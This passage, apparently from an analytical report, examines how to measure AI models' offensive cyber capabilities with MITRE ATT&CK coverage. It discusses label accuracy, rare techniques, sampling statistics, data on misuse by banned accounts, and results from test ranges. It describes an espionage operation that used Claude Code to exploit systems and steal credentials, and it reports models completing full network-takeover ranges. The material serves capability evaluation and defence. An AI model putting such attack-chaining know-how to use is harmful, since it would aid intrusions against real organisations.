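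In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They found that 574 had used Anthropic's models for Develop Capabilities (T1587), and 560 had used them for its sub-technique Malware Development (T1587.001). These counts are consistent, since the sub-technique's count is lower than its parent's and both are lower than the total. Adding them, however, would give 1,134 accounts, over 300 more than the study covered.

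The two figures are also more useful together. Of the 69% of accounts that used AI to develop capabilities, about 98% had developed malware, and only 14 accounts appear under the parent technique without also appearing under Malware Development. Reported alone, the parent's figure could suggest a wide range of preparations.

Another count from the same analysis is harder to interpret, because Guru and colleagues say in one place that the accounts used 482 unique sub-techniques and in another that they used 482 unique techniques. They mapped the activity to version 18, whose Enterprise matrix had 475 sub-techniques and less than half that many techniques, so 482 can't be a count of either alone. According to a footnote, the data also includes ATT&CK's Mobile matrix, although Enterprise entries account for 99% of the observations.

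| If someone divides 482 by | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise sub-techniques | 475 | 101% |
| Enterprise techniques and sub-techniques | 691 | 70% |
| The same, plus all Mobile entries | about 816 | about 59% |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison, though it uses the current size of the Mobile matrix, 125 entries, which may have been slightly different in version 18. If the 482 were all sub-techniques, the accounts would have used more than 90% of the sub-techniques in the two matrices. That seems unlikely, since Guru and colleagues report that several standard kinds of attack were notably less common in their data. The 482 most likely includes both techniques and sub-techniques, but the analysis doesn't say so.

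The same analysis does give a total for one tactic, Defense Evasion. Guru and colleagues found half of its techniques (32 of 64), counting 25 from the Enterprise matrix and 7 from Mobile together.

### Labels are less reliable at lower levels

A coverage score also depends on whether the labels are correct, and there is some evidence that people and programs have more trouble with specific labels than with general ones. Crossman, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Multi-Label Hierarchical Classification Models for MITRE ATT&CK Text Tagging*, built a system at the bank JPMorganChase to label sentences from threat reports. They trained it on four fifths of a set of 14,405 sentences, each of which the bank's specialists had labelled with one tactic and one technique. For each remaining sentence, the system chose the three most likely tactics, then the three most likely techniques under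 each, giving nine tactic-technique pairs.

The correct tactic was among the three tactics in 2,724 of 2,881 sentences (94.6%), and the correct pair was among the nine pairs in 2,381 (82.6%). Part of this drop comes from the scoring method, because the system could get the pair right only if it had found the tactic first. Of the 500 sentences where it missed the pair, it missed the tactic in 157 and found the tactic but missed the technique in 343. When the tactic was right, the system found the technique about 87% of the time.

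These scores are also high partly because the system had several guesses. With one guess, a similar model got the tactic right in 82% of sentences, compared with 59% for GPT-4o. The system did worse on a different kind of text, threat scenarios that the bank's specialists had written for the bank's own applications. It found only 41% of the tactics in these, and 66% after Crossman and colleagues retrained it on similar scenarios. They didn't test sub-techniques.

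The study of Linux activity logs by Lupinacci and colleagues also scores models on sub-techniques. Every model's hit rate was lower for exact sub-techniques than for techniques, but the two rates come from different sets of tests. The technique rate covers all 347 tests, while the sub-technique rate covers only the 214 whose official label is a sub-technique. If those 214 were easier than the rest, the true drop could be larger than the gap between the two rates, and if they were harder, it could be smaller.

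The comparison of completed and failed attacks is better evidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with ATT&CK descriptions to consult, was the best of the models run on the researchers' own machines. It identified the technique in 64% of completed attacks and 69% of failed ones, but the exact sub-technique in 60% of completed attacks and 31% of failed ones. This may be because the detail that distinguishes one sub-technique from another appears only late in an attack.

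Many AI evaluation runs end in failure, and someone labelling them from their logs may assign a failure to the wrong sub-technique. This makes the model look worse at one variant and leaves another apparently untested. The mistake doesn't affect technique-level scores if both variants have the same parent.

Lupinacci and colleagues also noticed that all the models sometimes gave the right name for a technique with the wrong ID, or the right ID with the wrong name. Adding a complete list of IDs and names to the instructions raised the hit rates of the seven local models by an average of 6.4 percentage points for techniques and 7.7 for sub-techniques. An evaluator can catch this error by recording both the name and the ID and checking that they match.

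### Partial credit for a near miss

An exact-match score treats all wrong labels alike. If the correct label is LSASS Memory, a labeller who chooses Security Account Manager gets zero, the same as one who chooses a technique for altering websites. Hierarchical precision and recall give partial credit for the first mistake.

To calculate them, add every label's ancestors to the list. If P is the resulting set for the labeller's answer and T is the set for the correct answer, then:

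- hierarchical precision = number of entries in both P and T ÷ number of entries in P
- hierarchical recall = number of entries in both P and T ÷ number of entries in T

Low precision means the labeller added incorrect labels, and low recall means the labeller missed correct ones. If the correct answer is LSASS Memory, T contains that sub-technique, its parent technique OS Credential Dumping, and the tactic Credential Access.

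| Correct label | Labeller's answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSASS Memory | LSASS Memory | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| LSASS Memory | Security Account Manager | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| LSASS Memory | OS Credential Dumping | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| OS Credential Dumping | LSASS Memory | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| LSASS Memory | A technique under another tactic | 0 | 0 |

In the two middle rows, a cautious labeller who stops at the parent keeps perfect precision but loses recall, while one who guesses at a sub-technique when the log supports only the parent keeps perfect recall but loses precision. The second mistake is usually worse for a claim about what a model can do, because it credits the model with something the evidence doesn't show. To score a whole evaluation, the usual method is to add up the overlaps and the set sizes across all runs before dividing.

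ATT&CK's tactics complicate the calculation because a technique can belong to several. Valid Accounts belongs to four. If its sub-techniques also belonged to all four, confusing two of them would leave five of six entries correct (the four tactics and the parent), a score of 83%. The same mistake under OS Credential Dumping, which has one tactic, scores 67%. Leaving the tactics out, or including only the one that the action served in that run, is simpler. Without tactics, choosing the wrong sub-technique of the right parent always scores 50%.

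These measures show how well two sets of labels agree, such as those from a log-reading program and those from an expert. They can't replace a roll-up rule, because a labeller can get full marks for describing a run in which the model failed.

### When the finer level is useful

Sub-techniques are most useful when the variants require different skills or affect different victims. OS Credential Dumping, for example, includes LSASS Memory, which applies to Windows, and a separate sub-technique for Linux password files. If a model can manage only the Linux version, a pass for the parent technique would mislead a company that runs only Windows. Sub-techniques also help explain a high figure for a parent, as with malware in Anthropic's data, and show whether two models passed the same technique in the same way.

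Testing at the lowest level takes more work, however, because the evaluator has to cover 479 sub-techniques plus every technique that has none, instead of 227 techniques. An evaluator with time for 2,270 runs could test each technique ten times, but each lowest-level entry fewer than five times. With so few runs, much of the difference between two sub-techniques' results could be luck.

Testing more variants of a technique is worth the extra runs if the evaluator has good reason to expect different results and can confirm from the logs which variant the model used. If several variants need the same skill, it is usually better to test one of them under different conditions, such as with and without security software. A model that passes one variant of process injection on an undefended machine will probably pass some of the others, but it might fail the same variant when security software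 is running.

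## What can be concluded about rare techniques?

A technique can be rare in three ways. It may rarely appear in reports of real attacks, attackers may rarely ask AI models for help with it, or evaluators may rarely test it. All three leave an empty or nearly empty cell on a heatmap, so people can easily mistake one for another. But they have different causes, and none of them shows that a technique is unimportant.

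### Techniques that few reports mention

ATT&CK's records depend on public reports, which leave out most attacks and describe the rest selectively. MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings*, a call for companies to share data on techniques they had seen, lists five biases in public reporting:

- novelty bias: authors report new techniques and skip the ones attackers use over and over
- visibility bias: an organisation sees some techniques and misses others
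- producer bias: some organisations publish much more than others, and their customers may not be typical
- victim bias: some kinds of victim are more likely to report an attack or to appear in a report
- availability bias: authors include the techniques that come easily to mind

Because of novelty bias, a technique can be rare in reports precisely because it is too ordinary to mention.

MITRE also distinguishes underreported from unreported behaviour. A behaviour is underreported if attackers are probably using it but the evidence is circumstantial or too sensitive to publish. It is unreported if there is no known case of attackers using it, as with a trick that a red team has just published. In either case, the technique's page may have no examples of real use.

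ATT&CK's records of which groups use which techniques are thin. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) found that of the 839 entries in version 15.1, including those for mobile devices and industrial systems, 388 (46%) had no link to any hacking group and 147 had a link to only one. Some of the 147 do seem to be one group's speciality, but APT28 was the only group linked to Network Denial of Service, a fairly common kind of attack that other groups have very likely used.

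Other public reports fill some of these gaps. Saha and colleagues searched reports listed by Malpedia, a larger catalogue of malware and hacking groups, and found 248 entries that ATT&CK hadn't linked to any group. ATT&CK's curators also seem to miss techniques in reports they have already used. Saha and colleagues found 470 entries mentioned by ID in 122 of ATT&CK's own source reports, which covered 63 groups, while ATT&CK's profiles of all 152 groups contained only 451.

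### What 83 incident reports contain

Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, show how lopsided the reports themselves are. They extracted 2,076 sentences, mostly from case summaries, from 83 reports on The DFIR Report, a website that publishes detailed analyses of intrusions. Two of the researchers divided the reports between them and labelled each sentence with whichever of 211 techniques it described, ignoring sub-techniques. They found at least one technique in 1,281 sentences and none in the other 795.

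Only 114 of the 211 techniques appeared. Ten techniques received about half of the 2,028 labels, while 56 received five or fewer, including 27 that received only one. The most common technique, Command and Scripting Interpreter, received 229 labels.

The two annotators checked their agreement on a random tenth of the sentences, relabelled 981 sentences where it was low, and then checked a tenth of those. Their average agreement was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They passed their quality threshold of 0.7 for 65 of the 114 techniques. A technique that appears in a single sentence probably didn't come up in these checks, so the 0.68 is weak evidence about the labels for the rarest techniques.

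The 97 techniques that never appeared make up 46% of the list, but probably a very small share of what attackers do in incidents like these. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of techniques seen exactly once (27) by the total number of labels (2,028), which suggests that about 1.3% of the labels on further sentences of this kind would be for techniques not yet seen. The true figure for a new report is probably higher, because sentences from the same report tend to repeat the same techniques.

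Other collections have similarly uneven coverage. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026), a study of 90 reports about three well-known incidents, finds that 55 of the 82 techniques in its data appear at most five times. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) covers all 15 tactics but only 146 sub-techniques, less than a third of those in the catalogue.

Unlike incident reports, security software can detect techniques that no author would bother to describe. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Key Results* covers 1.6 million detections from August 2021 to September 2023. The table compares these detections with the incident reports and with Cyentia's study of 22 public sources from 2022 and 2023.

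| Study | Evidence | Techniques seen | At the finer level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | 83 incident reports | 114 of 211 (54%) | Not studied |
| Cyentia | 22 public sources of statistics | 64% | 15% of sub-techniques |
| Center for Threat-Informed Defense | 1.6 million detections | 173 of 201 (86%) | 353 of 625 techniques and sub-techniques (56%) |

The sources agree fairly well about which techniques are common. Eight of the ten most common techniques in the incident reports are also among the 15 most common in the detections. The sources agree much less about which techniques are missing, so an evaluator shouldn't call a technique rare based on one source alone.

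Detection data has its own biases. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns that software assigned most of the labels without any manual check, and that changes over time may reflect changes in what defenders can detect more than changes in what attackers do. Scheduled Task/Job was the most common technique in the Center's previous collection but wasn't in the top 15 in this one.

Even a technique that really is rare can matter a great deal. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) examines attacks that reach victims through software they trust. It finds that most of its scenarios share a core of techniques, while other techniques appear in only one scenario. Those techniques will look unimportant in any overall count, although one type of attack may depend on them.

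### Techniques that few people request or test

Requests to AI models provide separate evidence. Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 observations of misuse, in which several staples of real attacks were uncommon, including attacks on Active Directory, Kerberos tickets (part of Windows' network login system) and cloud infrastructure. Lateral movement made up only 0.7% of the observations, although it was a marker of high-risk accounts.

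Attackers may rarely ask for help with a technique because they already have good tools for it, or because current models do it badly. In the second case, requests could rise quickly after a better model comes out, so past requests are a poor guide to what a new model will make possible. The data also covers only banned accounts with enough detail to map to ATT&CK, so it would miss an attacker who ran an open model on a private computer.

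Evaluators' choice of techniques depends heavily on which tests they can build. According to *AgentCyberRange* (2026), public benchmarks capture isolated skills but often leave out the structure of a realistic intrusion, such as gaining a foothold and spreading to other machines. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) says that existing benchmarks don't cover exploit chaining or command and control, although 3CB does have one command-and-control task. Attackers do all of these things routinely. Two of the ten most common techniques in the incident reports, Ingress Tool Transfer and Application Layer Protocol, are command-and-control techniques.

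### What ten failures show

Suppose an evaluator writes a task for a rare technique, runs the model on it ten times, and sees no success. If the model's true success rate on that task is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. This equals 5% when p ≈ 26%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. The evaluator can reasonably rule out a success rate above 26%, but not one of 20%. A model with a 20% success rate would fail all ten runs about 11% of the time, and an attacker who could try ten times would have an 89% chance of at least one success.

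More runs lower the bound, but slowly.

| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The problem gets worse across a whole catalogue, because some entries will show no success by bad luck. If an evaluator ran one task ten times for each of the 706 entries in the current Enterprise matrix, a model with a 20% success rate on every task would show no success on about 76 entries. A heatmap would show these as gaps in the model's ability, but in a second round of tests most of the gaps would appear at different entries.

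### Ten runs of one task are not ten tasks

The 26% applies only to the task the evaluator ran. Repeating that task provides no information about other tasks for the same technique, which may be much easier or harder.

If an evaluator chooses m tasks at random from all those that could fairly represent a technique, and runs each one n times, the variance of the average score is:

variance = B/m + W/(m × n)

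B is the variance in the model's true success rate across tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

Suppose the model's average success rate across all possible tasks is 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between tasks. Then B is 0.09 and W is 0.16. The standard error, roughly the typical size of the error in the score, depends much more on the number of tasks than on the number of runs.

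| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 10 runs | 10 | 33 points |
| 1 task, 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 30 points |
| 3 tasks, 10 runs each | 30 | 19 points |
| 10 tasks, 1 run each | 10 | 16 points |
| 30 tasks, 1 run each | 30 | 9 points |

Ten tasks run once each tell us more about a model's ability with a rare technique than one task run a thousand times. But someone has to write the ten tasks, and a single run of each gives little idea of which ones the model can solve reliably.

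Three tasks per technique is still very few. By the same calculation as before, a model that fails all three could still solve up to 63% of the possible tasks for that technique. This assumes that the model either always solves a given task or never does.

### The cost of testing everything

Testing one model in one set-up on three tasks for each of the 706 entries, with ten runs per task, would take 21,180 runs. Comparing five models in four set-ups each would take 423,600 runs.

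The runs need little supervision, but someone has to write and check 2,118 tasks, about 141 times as many as 3CB has. At two working days per task, this would take one person about 19 years. Calculating the results of parent techniques from their sub-techniques could reduce the work, but two days is probably optimistic for entries that need simulated employees or a large network. Each entry would still have only three tasks, and the last example shows that this is too few to rule much out.

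### Averaging over tasks or over techniques

Because full coverage takes so much work, most suites will have many tasks for a few techniques and one or none for the rest. The overall score then depends on whether the evaluator uses a **micro average**, which counts every task equally, or a **macro average**, which scores each technique separately and then counts every technique equally.

Suppose a suite has 30 tasks for scripting and one task for each of ten rare techniques. A model solves 27 of the scripting tasks and two of the others. Its micro average is 29/40, or 73%, and its macro average is (0.9 + 2)/11, or 26%. The micro average mostly measures scripting. The macro average gives the rare techniques much more weight but is much less stable, since solving one more rare-technique task would raise it by 9 percentage points and the micro average by only 2.5.

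Ryan and colleagues asked seven openly available language models to label the sentences from the incident reports, and they report both averages of each model's F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The best micro-averaged score was 0.22, from DeepSeek-V2.5. About four in five of its labels were wrong (precision 0.21), and it missed about three quarters of the correct ones (recall 0.23). The best macro-averaged score was 0.15, from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, so the models did even worse when rare techniques counted as much as common ones.

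Giving that Llama model relevant passages from ATT&CK's documentation produced a micro average of 0.32 and a macro average of 0.28. The macro average was nearly double the best result without the passages, which suggests that they helped most with rare techniques. The macro scores are shaky, though, because 27 of the 114 techniques that appeared had only one label each, and those 27 account for nearly a quarter of the average's weight.

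These models are older, so their low scores don't show what the best current ones can do. The scores are still much lower than the 0.79 to 0.97 reported for several earlier labelling tools. Ryan and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in method, including the earlier tools' restriction to the 50 most common techniques, which makes a high score easier to get.

Small numbers can also mislead researchers who repeat their experiments. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, trained a small model to match known software flaws to techniques. They had about 1,200 expert-labelled examples and tested whether adding examples labelled by a language model would help. A single comparison suggested that the added examples did harm, but an average over five repetitions suggested a small benefit. A further replication, with between 100 and 984 added examples, found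 no reliable benefit at any size. With 984 added examples, the macro-averaged F1 fell by 0.04.

The first two verdicts were wrong because the researchers had kept whichever saved version of the model did best on the 121 test examples, so each reported score was the highest of dozens of noisy ones. Evaluators of AI attackers make the same mistake if they try many set-ups on a few tasks and report the best success rate. The successes are real, but the rate is probably too high. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the set-up on one group of tasks and measuring its success rate on another.

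### Borrowing evidence from sibling sub-techniques

When a sub-technique has too few tests, evaluators can also use results from its siblings, the other sub-techniques of the same parent. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy went further and merged every sub-technique into its parent, because they had too few examples to tell the variants apart. They then dropped techniques with fewer than five training examples, which left 57 techniques.

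Partial pooling is less drastic, because it mixes an entry's own result with its siblings' average:

estimate = w × own success rate + (1 − w) × siblings' average, where w = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of tests of the entry itself, and k is the number of tests the siblings' average counts for. The more alike siblings usually are, the larger k should be. Suppose the siblings' average is 80% and k is 4. If the model failed both of the entry's own tests, the estimate would be 53%. If it failed all 20 of 20 tests, the estimate would be 13%, because the entry's own results would outweigh the siblings'.

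Using the average result on tested sub-techniques to estimate performance on their untested siblings is reasonable when they all need much the same skill, as many forms of process injection probably do. It isn't justified when they need different skills or apply to different systems. For example, success at extracting credentials from Linux password files is poor evidence of success at extracting them from LSASS memory on Windows. The average will also be too high for the untested sub-techniques if evaluators tested the easy ones and left the hard ones.

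The closest relatives of a technique may not be its siblings anyway. Saha and colleagues looked at which techniques the same groups use. Malicious Link and Spearphishing Link had one of the strongest associations, with a co-occurrence rate of 0.95 out of 1, but they belong to different parents. An evaluator might learn more about one from tests of the other than from tests of its siblings. (Groups may also use two techniques together because the attack needs both, which doesn't mean that both take the same skill.)

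Evaluators can check whether pooling works by withholding the results for a well-tested sub-technique, predicting them from its siblings, and comparing the prediction with the actual results. If the siblings predict no better than the average over the whole catalogue, evaluators have no reason to favour them. A pooled estimate is a prediction, so it shouldn't count towards demonstrated coverage. Pooling also shouldn't hide a confirmed success, since one working variant may be all an attacker needs.

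### Choosing which techniques to test

An evaluator who can't test everything can test a random sample. Testing 60 of the 706 entries, with three tasks per entry and ten runs per task, would take 1,800 runs. If the model met the success threshold on 30 of the 60, it would probably meet it on between 38% and 62% of the whole catalogue, assuming the tasks were fair. If an entry is impractical to test, the evaluator should report it as untested, because replacing it with an easier one would bias the sample.

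Although random sampling works well for estimating a percentage, it is a poor way to find the most dangerous abilities. Suppose experts judge that 50 of the 706 entries could contribute to especially serious harm. A random sample of 60 would include only about four of them on average. Sampling by how often attackers use each technique wouldn't necessarily help. In the detection data, the top 15 techniques make up 82% of sightings, so if 60 draws were weighted by frequency, about 49 would be from those 15.

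Evaluators can instead sample more heavily from the entries with the greatest potential for harm. For example, they could randomly choose 30 of the 50 high-harm entries and 30 of the other 656. If the model passes 12 of the first group (40%) and 21 of the second (70%), its raw pass rate is 33 out of 60, or 55%. As an estimate for the whole catalogue, this gives the high-harm group far too much weight. Weighting each group by its true size gives (50 × 0.4 + 656 × 0.7)/706, or about 68%.

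This design gives a fairly precise result for the high-harm group and a usable estimate for the catalogue, but only if the evaluators choose entries at random within each group. If they hand-pick the entries, they may still find serious dangers, but they can't estimate a percentage for the entries they left out.

Choosing the high-harm entries also takes judgement. Experts who rely on published incidents will overlook harmful techniques that few reports mention, so some tests are worth keeping for the entries they did not choose. The Frontier Model Forum's method, which works back from disaster scenarios to the steps that limit attackers, depends less on how often a technique appears in reports. But it can miss a route to disaster that nobody has thought of, whereas a random draw might include a step from that route.

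## Does covering more techniques make a model more dangerous?

A model that can carry out more techniques has more ways to attack, so other things being equal it is more dangerous. But the number of techniques is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. In Anthropic's study of accounts it had banned, attackers who used AI for many techniques were only slightly riskier than those who used it for few. Tests on simulated networks also suggest that models with similar scores on individual tasks can differ greatly in their ability to finish a whole attack.

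### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

Guru and colleagues collected 13,873 observations from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, mapped the summaries to ATT&CK, and gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100.

The score adds three parts: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues chose addition because traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply factors like these, so a zero for one makes the whole risk zero. If someone uses a model to write working malware but there is no sign yet of a victim, multiplying by an impact of zero would give the case a score of zero, while adding still counts the user's threat and the model's contribution. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning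 a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

The correlation between an account's number of techniques and its risk score was 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve and you pick two accounts at random, the one with more techniques will have the higher risk score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated.

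Breadth doesn't explain the rise in risk over the year either. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, but the median number of techniques was 16 in both. The mix of techniques did change. Observations of Account Discovery (finding out what accounts exist on a system or network) rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk.

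Skilled attackers didn't use many more techniques than unskilled ones. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. The kind of technique mattered more. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some techniques, including credential dumping and web shells (programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely), were three to five times as common in the highest-risk group.

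One account, which got the maximum score of 100, belonged to GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a state-sponsored espionage operation that it disrupted in November 2025. The attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a machine set up for hacking and connected it to open-source penetration testing tools. The model executed commands, exploited vulnerabilities, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, and needed human input at only a few key moments. The operation compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

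Yet GTG-1002 used only 30 techniques, across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to scaffolding, the software around a model. In this case, it let the model chain the stages of an attack by itself. ATT&CK had no entry for this kind of orchestration, so Anthropic wants MITRE to add new categories.

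### How much weight the study can bear

Anthropic chose these 832 accounts because it had enough detail to map their activity, and this selection could distort the correlation between breadth and risk in either direction. If investigators notice accounts that do either many different things or one alarming thing, accounts that do a few unalarming things will be missing from the data, and the correlation will look weaker than it is among attackers in general. But investigators may also look harder at the accounts that worry them most and find more techniques there, which would make the correlation look stronger.

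The risk score is Anthropic's own, and a ranking by number of victims or money lost might look different. Some findings also result partly from how the score is calculated. Guru and colleagues say that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells carry the highest risk weight in their scoring, so accounts that used them were bound to score higher. The score also includes the model's contribution, so attackers who leave most of the work to the model will score higher for that reason alone. GTG-1002 is a good example of a dangerous operation with an ordinary number of techniques, but its score is weak evidence that orchestration causes danger.

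Guru and colleagues checked one possible source of circularity. When they removed the user's technical sophistication from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the rank correlation across all 832 accounts was 0.96. They report no similar check for the technique weights. Circularity is less of a concern for the weak result on breadth, because weighting techniques would, if anything, tend to raise the scores of accounts that used more of them.

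The study's biggest limitation for evaluating AI models is that it compares users rather than models. They all used Anthropic's models, so the differences between them mostly reflect what they wanted to do and what they built around the model. A low-risk user with 30 techniques may have had the same model as GTG-1002. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model that can perform 200 techniques is more dangerous than one that can perform 20. To find out, researchers would need to compare several models' technique scores with their success in complete attacks.

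### Alternatives and stages

Coverage is also likely to predict danger poorly for a mathematical reason. Techniques under one tactic are often alternatives, so an attacker who wants a password needs only one way of getting it. But the stages of an attack have to connect, so an attacker who gets the password but can't reach the next machine may have achieved nothing. Averaging over techniques ignores this difference between alternatives and necessary stages.

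Suppose an attack must achieve four goals, and the catalogue lists five techniques for each. Suppose also that each technique a model has mastered works against only 30% of targets, independently of the other techniques.

| Model | Techniques mastered for each goal | Coverage | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 0 | 75% | 0% |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 0.8% |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 40% | 7% |
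| D | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 48% |

Model A covers almost twice as many techniques as C but can never finish an attack, because it has no way to reach the fourth goal. Breadth still matters. D is far more dangerous than B because its extra techniques give it several options at every stage, so it is less likely to get stuck on a particular target.

Real attacks are less tidy, since an attacker can sometimes skip a stage and one defence may block several techniques. But an attacker with no way to achieve an essential goal will fail, however skilled they are at the others.

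### How small failure rates add up

How dangerous a model is also depends on how reliably it performs each step of an attack. If an attack has 20 steps and a model succeeds at each 95% of the time, independently, it will complete the whole attack 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it can try each step twice, its chance of success at each step rises to 99.75%, and its chance of completing the attack rises to 95%.

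| Twenty-step attack | Average success per attempt | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Every step succeeds 95% of the time, one try each | 95% | 36% |
| The same, with two tries each | 95% | 95% |
| The same, but defenders notice half of all failures and end the attack | 95% | 59% |
| Nineteen steps always succeed and one never does | 95% | 0% |

The four cases have the same average, so a score based on separate tasks can't distinguish them. In the last case, retrying is useless because the model lacks a skill it needs. In the other three, the failures happen by chance, and how much they matter depends on whether the target allows another attempt.

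AI agents can often retry, and larger budgets give them more chances. AISI has warned that standard evaluations may underestimate models because they cap how long an agent can work. When AISI tested the security of its own research platform, rather than a test network, it found a flaw that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Exploiting the flaw took a chain of five independent steps, and AISI reports that one frontier model found the attack for under £150 in tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge.

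### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Instead of counting techniques, evaluators can ask which stages of an attack take the most resources. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind took this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They reasoned that the main danger of AI is that it could greatly reduce the resources those stages need. They derived seven typical attacks, including phishing, malware and denial of service, from over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and from other incident records. They then divided attacks into the seven phases of the Cyber Kill Chain and looked for bottlenecks.

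The researchers estimated costs by asking ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to replicate 13 major attacks, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. They estimated the days of work and direct expenses for each phase, and the researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

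Weaponization, the preparation of malicious code, took about 36% of an attack's resources on average, reconnaissance 19%, and installation 3%. If AI eliminated the resources needed for weaponization, the average attack would require about a third less, while doing the same for installation would hardly change the total. A simple coverage score doesn't reflect this difference.

The estimates are rough, because each expert initially assessed only two attacks, and a single case can dominate an average. Leaving out SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign, reduces the average cost of the final phase from $525,000 to $16,500. The bottlenecks also depend on the attacker, since a phase that costs a Google specialist very little could still stop a beginner.

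Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 private capture-the-flag challenges to test the skills they had identified as bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now long out of date, solved 11. Its success rate was 40% for operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only 6.25% for exploiting vulnerabilities. These results are success rates, whereas the framework is meant to measure how much a model reduces an attacker's costs. A model that solves 40% of tasks might save an attacker 40% of the cost, or almost nothing if someone has to check all its work.

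DeepMind's costs and Anthropic's risk scores seem to point to different phases of an attack. Weaponization was the most expensive phase in DeepMind's survey, but Anthropic found that malware development was common among both low-risk and high-risk accounts. Both findings can be true. Attackers may ask for help with malware because it takes so long to write, while those who use AI inside a victim's network are closer to causing harm. An evaluator who used only one of these measures could miss either the time attackers save on malware or the greater risk from AI use inside a network.

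### Testing whole scenarios

Other evaluators test whether a model can carry out a complete attack, as Irregular does with CyScenarioBench. Its staff analyse a real incident, extract the attacker's decisions and constraints, and arrange them in an attack tree, which sets out the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. They then build a new environment based on the tree. Unlike an average, an attack tree can represent both alternatives and steps that depend on one another.

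The benchmark has three levels: single tasks, paths along one branch of a tree, and full campaigns with several possible routes. Some scenarios include simulated employees who respond to attempts to deceive them, and how cautious they are depends on their job. In others, the model has to get login details from a recording of a meeting.

Models can score very differently on separate tasks and on scenarios. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on separate network-attack tasks and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 100%. On the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, they averaged 27% and 59%. The task scores alone would make the two models look nearly equal.

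GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on those tasks also didn't carry over to the scenarios. Some scenario steps may be harder, or involve skills such as evasion, on which it scored only 52%. But in a scenario the model also has to choose a route, keep track of what it has learned, and recover from its own mistakes. Irregular says that task-only tests miss failures of this kind and therefore underestimate the risk. It seems to me that they overestimate it, since missing a model's failures makes the model look more capable.

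*AgentCyberRange* reports related problems in the systems tested, including long attack chains that stall after the initial break-in and results that vary a lot from run to run.

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate range, has about 20 machines. The attack begins with reconnaissance and ends with control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

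The average of 22 steps combines two different kinds of run. Three runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, not much further than Opus 4.6 got. Reporting only "69% of steps completed" would hide both the full takeovers and the early failures.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be luck. The newer version also completed AISI's industrial range, which the first version couldn't, and this is better evidence that it had improved. Mythos Preview also solved the six longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrower tests every time, although experts would need at least eight hours for each. Those tasks could no longer measure further improvement, while the range still could.

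Like many test networks, The Last Ones has no active defenders. By mid-2026 it was also becoming too easy to be useful for comparing the best models, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it, as The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports.

### The December 2026 result

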